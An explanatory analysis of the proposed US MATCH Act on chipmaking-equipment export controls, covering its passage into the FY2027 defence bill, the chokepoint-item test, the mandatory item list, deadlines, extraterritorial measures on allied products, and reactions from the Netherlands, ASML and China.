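BIS revised its equipment controls almost every year until early 2025 and then stopped. The MATCH Act would require a revision every year. The head of BIS and the Secretary of State would have to identify the Chinese factories that warrant strict controls and every chokepoint item, meaning a machine or part that China cannot yet make well enough in large numbers. The Commerce Department would then write corresponding rules. If allied countries did not adopt equivalent controls, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' products.

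### From separate bill to defence bill

The MATCH Act was not yet law on 9 December 2026. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington State, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in April, with five co-sponsors from each party. A Senate version, S. 4281, has a similar policy of denying licences.

Later that month, Baumgartner rewrote the bill for the House Foreign Affairs Committee (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he offered a third version as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Chalfant (2026) reports in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that by late August the Senate's defence bill included the act and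 two bills on AI chips.

On 8 December the House and Senate released defence-bill drafts with identical wording on export controls, according to Stan (2026) in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*. The House draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House could vote on it that week, Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The Senate would then have to pass it and the president would have to sign it. The identical wording improves the MATCH Act's chances because the chambers have nothing left to negotiate on export controls.

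The three export-control bills gained support after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the suspected diversion of AI chips to China, according to a report in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). Because the suspected diversion involved finished chips, the act's progress is weak evidence of how Congress judged its provisions on tools.

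### The test, applied to an etching machine

Under the June amendment, an item is a chokepoint item if officials determine that no country of concern produces it "in high volume and with capabilities comparable to" the American and allied product. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, of which only China matters for chipmaking tools. The Secretary of State can add other countries that are under a US arms embargo.

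The April bill would have required officials to compare Chinese products with those of the "global market leader" on the day the act became law. If a Chinese company led the market, officials would have had to compare its products with themselves. The fixed date could also have kept an item on the list after China had learned to make it. The committee text dropped the date, and the June amendment replaced the market leader with American and allied suppliers.

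Neither "high volume" nor "comparable" is defined. Suppose an American company sells a machine that etches the vertical holes in memory stacks at 6 micrometres per minute, and a Chinese company sells a similar machine that etches at 5. The American machine is too slow for the US entry on such tools, 3B001.c.4, which starts above 7, so the test would decide whether it goes on the list.

On speed alone the two look comparable, since a hole 50 micrometres deep takes 10 minutes on the Chinese machine and a little over 8 on the American one. But suppose the American machine is running 90% of the time and the Chinese one only 70%, because it breaks down more often:

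American machine: 6 × 0.90 = 5.4 micrometres per minute on average

Chinese machine: 5 × 0.70 = 3.5 micrometres per minute on average

A factory would then need 54% more of the Chinese machines for the same output. It might also have to discard more wafers if the Chinese machine etched less evenly. Officials could reasonably call the machines comparable because both can make the holes, or not comparable because the Chinese machine makes them at a much higher cost.

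The result also depends on how broadly officials define the product. If they compare the Chinese machine with the best allied one, which might etch 10 micrometres per minute, China has nothing comparable and every American machine of this kind goes on the list. If they treat slower machines as a separate product, the American machine in the example could stay off the list.

"High volume" is just as open to interpretation. If Chinese companies sell 60 of these machines a year and Chinese memory makers want 200, those sales could count as high volume for a specialised tool, but they meet less than a third of demand. Officials would also have to decide whether a machine counts as Chinese production if it needs an imported power generator. It would be sensible to count only machines that China could keep making without allied parts, because the act is also meant to cut off those parts.

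The June amendment leaves these choices to the officials, who must start each review by working out how to apply the test. They could borrow from the older US standard of foreign availability, which at least ties both terms to a purpose. Under that standard, the alternative must be good and plentiful enough to make the control ineffective. The 60 Chinese machines would then matter only if advanced fabs could buy enough of them to avoid a shortage.

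### What goes on the list from the start

Each version of the act also names items that officials must list regardless of how they assess China's progress. The table shows how this minimum list changed, along with the deadline for the new rules. The December row is based on Busan Ilbo.

| Version | Items that must be on the list | Deadline for rules |
|---|---|---|
| April bill | All equipment, materials and software that already need a US licence for any destination in a country of concern; all DUV immersion scanners, through-silicon-via tools, cryogenic etching machines and cobalt deposition machines; 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993, except items that officials find do not qualify | 150 days |
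| Committee text, April | Equipment, software and parts for which the United States or an ally already presumes denial; 3B001 and 3B002; 3B993.f.1 without one parameter | 240 days |
| June amendment | 3B001 and 3B002; 3B993.f.1 without the same parameter | 240 days |
| December defence bill | Items including DUV immersion scanners and advanced machines for hybrid and thermocompression bonding | 150 days |

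The committee and June texts omit parameter 3B993.f.1.b.2, which is evidently the overlay range of 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres. That leaves only the resolution limit, which covers every immersion scanner but no dry ones. Immersion scanners with an overlay above 2.40 nanometres would therefore need a licence for any buyer in China, and officials would review applications under a presumption of denial.

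This has the same effect as the April bill's phrase "regardless of overlay", but it uses a formula that BIS has already published.

For other machines, the June amendment is much narrower than the April bill. The April bill covered via-etching machines of any speed, while the June minimum includes only those that meet the limits in 3B001. The June minimum also leaves out the rest of 3B993, which covers many etching, deposition, annealing and inspection machines. American and Japanese toolmakers could keep selling these to ordinary Chinese fabs unless a review added them to the list.

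Most of what remains in the June minimum already needs a US licence for export to China. The main addition is the less accurate immersion scanners, which only ASML and Nikon sell in volume, so the Netherlands would bear most of the new cost. McGuire had wanted all of 3B993 applied to the whole of China. According to Busan Ilbo, he told Reuters that the December measures on equipment were weaker than the original bill.

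The December text goes further than the three earlier versions in one respect, because it names bonding machines. Thermocompression bonders are the more important addition for now, since today's HBM depends on them. How much the text covers depends on what "advanced" means, because ordinary processors and optical parts also need accurate bonders.

The April bill included materials that already needed a licence, but the June definition of a chokepoint item covers only equipment and its components. A yearly review under that definition could never add photoresist, even though losing it would affect a Chinese fab within about a year.

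#### Items that could not come off

The June minimum refers to the US entries as they stood on 1 January 2026, so BIS could not shrink it by rewriting 3B001. The fixed date would protect the controls from an administration that wanted to trade them away, but it would also stop officials from removing an item that China had learned to make. Shanghai Aishengna plans to build 20 immersion scanners in 2027. If its machines turned out to be good and it were building hundreds by 2030, the act would still require a ban on ASML's immersion scanners. The yearly review could add items and drop its own earlier additions, but it could not change the minimum.

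### The parts that officials must consider

Under the June amendment, officials must consider electrostatic chucks, deep ultraviolet light sources, optics, lasers, and "certain" radio-frequency generators and impedance-matching networks. Each of these parts goes on the list automatically only if an entry in the minimum already covers it.

To leave a part off the list, officials would have to send Congress their method and analysis, and certify that the US government has no information indicating that the part qualifies. If this requirement is read literally, a single intelligence report of a Chinese fab complaining about its domestic generators could prevent the certification. Listing a part requires only an analysis that supports the decision, so an official who is unsure will tend to list it.

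The committee text had the same requirement but referred to the wrong paragraph, which contained no parts. The June amendment corrected the reference.

RF generators would probably pass the test, because Chinese suppliers had less than 12% of their home market for RF power systems in 2024. The word "certain" lets officials leave out the standard models that ordinary machines use. The case for optics is stronger, because Chinese toolmakers have nothing comparable to Zeiss's lenses and mirrors.

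Listing a part would add little to the restrictions on sales to Chinese toolmakers, because the June amendment treats all their plants as "key" facilities, along with advanced-node fabs and certain fabs of companies that US law already singles out. Key facilities would lose access to almost everything the United States can control, whether or not it is a chokepoint item. A Japanese generator sold to Piotech, a Chinese toolmaker, usually needs no US licence now. Under the amendment it would need one, which officials would presumably refuse. Listing the generator as a chokepoint item would extend the ban to sales to distributors and ordinary fabs.

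The April bill covered more factories than the June amendment. It named Huawei and Hua Hong and included any company with a joint venture or research agreement with them. The amendment removed both names and the provision on partners, though it would still cover a Huawei fab that makes advanced chips.

### From the first review to expiry

The table uses the 150-day deadline from the December text and takes the other dates from the June amendment. The last column assumes that the president signs the bill on 31 December 2026.

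| Days after signing | Step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Talks with supplier countries begin | 31 December 2026 |
| 90 | Officials complete the first review of items and factories | 31 March 2027 |
| 120 | Officials report to Congress on the talks | 30 April 2027 |
| 150 | Commerce publishes rules for American items; officials certify that all supplier countries have matched them, or name those that have not | 30 May 2027 |
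| 180 | First annual report to Congress, with the list and the state of each country's controls | 29 June 2027 |
| Each later year | New review, rules and report | 2028 to 2031 |
| Five years | The act expires | 31 December 2031 |

Shortening the deadline for the rules from 240 days to 150 removes an inconsistency in the June amendment. In the annual report, officials must certify that exports of all listed equipment to countries of concern already require a licence. Under the 240-day deadline, they would have had to certify this 60 days before the rules were due.

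A shorter deadline also leaves less time for stockpiling. At the 2024 rate of 90 immersion scanners a year, ASML would ship about 37 to China in 150 days and 59 in 240. The difference of 22 machines matters because Huawei needs only ten to thirty to meet its 2026 target for AI chips. However, ASML's production schedule would limit any rush of orders, and its sales to China have fallen since 2024.

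The drawback is that allies would have little time to change their own laws. If the first review still comes on day 90, they would have 60 days to adopt whatever it added. In 2023, Japan took 114 days to go from its main proposal on chipmaking equipment to controls in force. The Dutch government would not need to wait for the review to control immersion scanners, because the act itself names them, but a part that the review added in March would be much harder for allies to control by the end of May.

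The June amendment allows one extension of up to 60 days. Commerce would have to certify that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" to adopt the controls, and explain what officials were doing to prevent stockpiling in the meantime.

#### Extending US rules to allied products

A supplier country is any country that makes a chokepoint item and is not a country of concern. Officials could certify full alignment only if every supplier country had matched the US controls, so each addition to the list could add a government to the talks. Adding thermocompression bonders, for example, would bring in South Korea and Singapore, and adding scanner optics would bring in Germany.

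If a country did not match the controls, the June amendment would require Commerce to extend US rules to its products. Commerce could do this in several ways:

- It could claim jurisdiction over any foreign product that contains controlled American parts, however small their share of its value. It could also cover products that contain a chip presumably made with American tools.
- It could restrict how foreign companies use American parts. For example, ASML gets many of its scanner lasers from its American subsidiary Cymer, and the United States could forbid their use in scanners for China.
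- It could remove the exemptions that allied countries now have under US rules.
- It could use General Prohibition 10, the rule against servicing items that someone obtained illegally, to stop foreign engineers from working in Chinese fabs.

These powers would cover nearly every modern machine but might not cover every part. A mirror or a ceramic chuck may contain no chip and no American material. Unless its maker used American technology or equipment, the United States could not easily block its sale and would have to rely on the German or Japanese government to do so.

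Stan reports that servicing would need a licence under the December text too. The June amendment defines servicing to include remote support, software updates, training and advice on maintenance. Each year officials would have to certify that they review applications for service licences "under the same standard" as exports, which means a presumption of denial. The April bill set a policy of denial, which is stricter.

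The act would exempt foreign-owned factories in China that already existed when it became law. Busan Ilbo expects this to protect the existing plants of Samsung and SK Hynix. A factory would lose the exemption if a Chinese company took it over.

If an ally later adopted the controls, the United States could lift its own rules for that country's products. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened its controls, including by approving too many licences.

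Another clause could undo much of this. It says that nothing in the act directs officials to adopt controls that allies do not match in practice. The clause protects American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign rivals, but an administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Netherlands could cite it as a reason not to tighten American rules.

#### Five reviews and little outside enforcement

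The June amendment would produce five reviews. It calls for a first review and then one a year "for five years", but the act would expire before the sixth. The duty to review the rules and the ban on weakening the minimum would end with the act. The rules BIS had already issued would probably remain in force, because BIS has its own authority to make them.

Officials could miss a deadline without much legal risk. The act adopts the provisions that shield other US export rules from most court challenges, so a toolmaker that objected to a listing, or an outside group that wanted a stricter one, could not easily sue. Congress would have to enforce the deadlines through hearings and budgets. The amendment provides no money for the reviews, and BIS is already short of staff.

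The quality of the list would also depend on information from companies, which could submit it confidentially. Officials could keep their reports to Congress confidential too. Some secrecy is unavoidable when the evidence comes from intelligence or a supplier's sales records, but outside engineers would see only the finished rule, as they did with BIS's faulty DRAM test, and could not check the reasoning behind it.

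### The dispute over the act

The sponsors argue in the April bill that adversaries are "exploiting gaps in the current export control regime", and that Chinese toolmakers should not benefit from American or allied parts. They also want American companies to be able to compete on equal terms. American Compass, a conservative policy group, made a similar argument about gaps when it wrote to House leaders with Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation.

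ASML and Tokyo Electron sold more to restricted Chinese companies while American toolmakers sold them less, which is strong evidence of gaps between countries' controls. That evidence supports common rules, but it doesn't show that a statute has to force them on allies. The US government's recent record is a better argument for a statute, because the government stopped updating its equipment controls in January 2025 and withdrew its restrictions on design software during trade talks.

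The Dutch government objects mainly to the act's reach beyond US borders, which it calls unacceptable between partners. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the act goes "way too far", and travelled to Washington on 9 December to lobby against it, Stan reports. Supporters can reply that the act starts with diplomacy and that an ally can avoid US rules by adopting controls with the same practical effect. But the Dutch government could still choose only how to carry out an American decision. The June amendment requires consultation with allies during the review, but gives them no vote and no way to appeal a listing.

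ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation. It also stands to lose sales, which IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts at up to $9 billion. That looks high for a single year at the current level of trade. China made up about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. At that share, $9 billion a year from China would imply total sales of $56 billion, but the company's 2024 total was less than $36 billion. ASML could also still sell dry scanners to China and supply the exempt foreign-owned fabs.

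The argument that the act would backfire is partly right, because a ban on immersion scanners would guarantee customers for Shanghai Aishengna and its rivals. But unlike a simple sales ban, the act would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from allied parts, making it harder for them to serve those customers. The outcome would depend on how well allies enforced the controls on parts, which are easier to smuggle than scanners.

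China's government has denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Retaliation is a serious possibility, because China has suspended its metals ban and its wider rare earth controls only until January 2027. It could let both return well before the act's rules would be due in May. Supporters can point out that China has retaliated against much narrower controls, and that the United States would end up with no controls if it gave way each time.

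The act would limit what the United States could concede in such a confrontation. In 2025 the two governments calmed their dispute partly because the United States could withdraw its software restrictions within weeks. Under the act, an administration could delay the deadline for allies by at most 60 days and could not drop the ban on immersion scanners without a new law. That would make the controls more credible to Chinese fabs planning their purchases, but American negotiators would have less to trade for rare earths.
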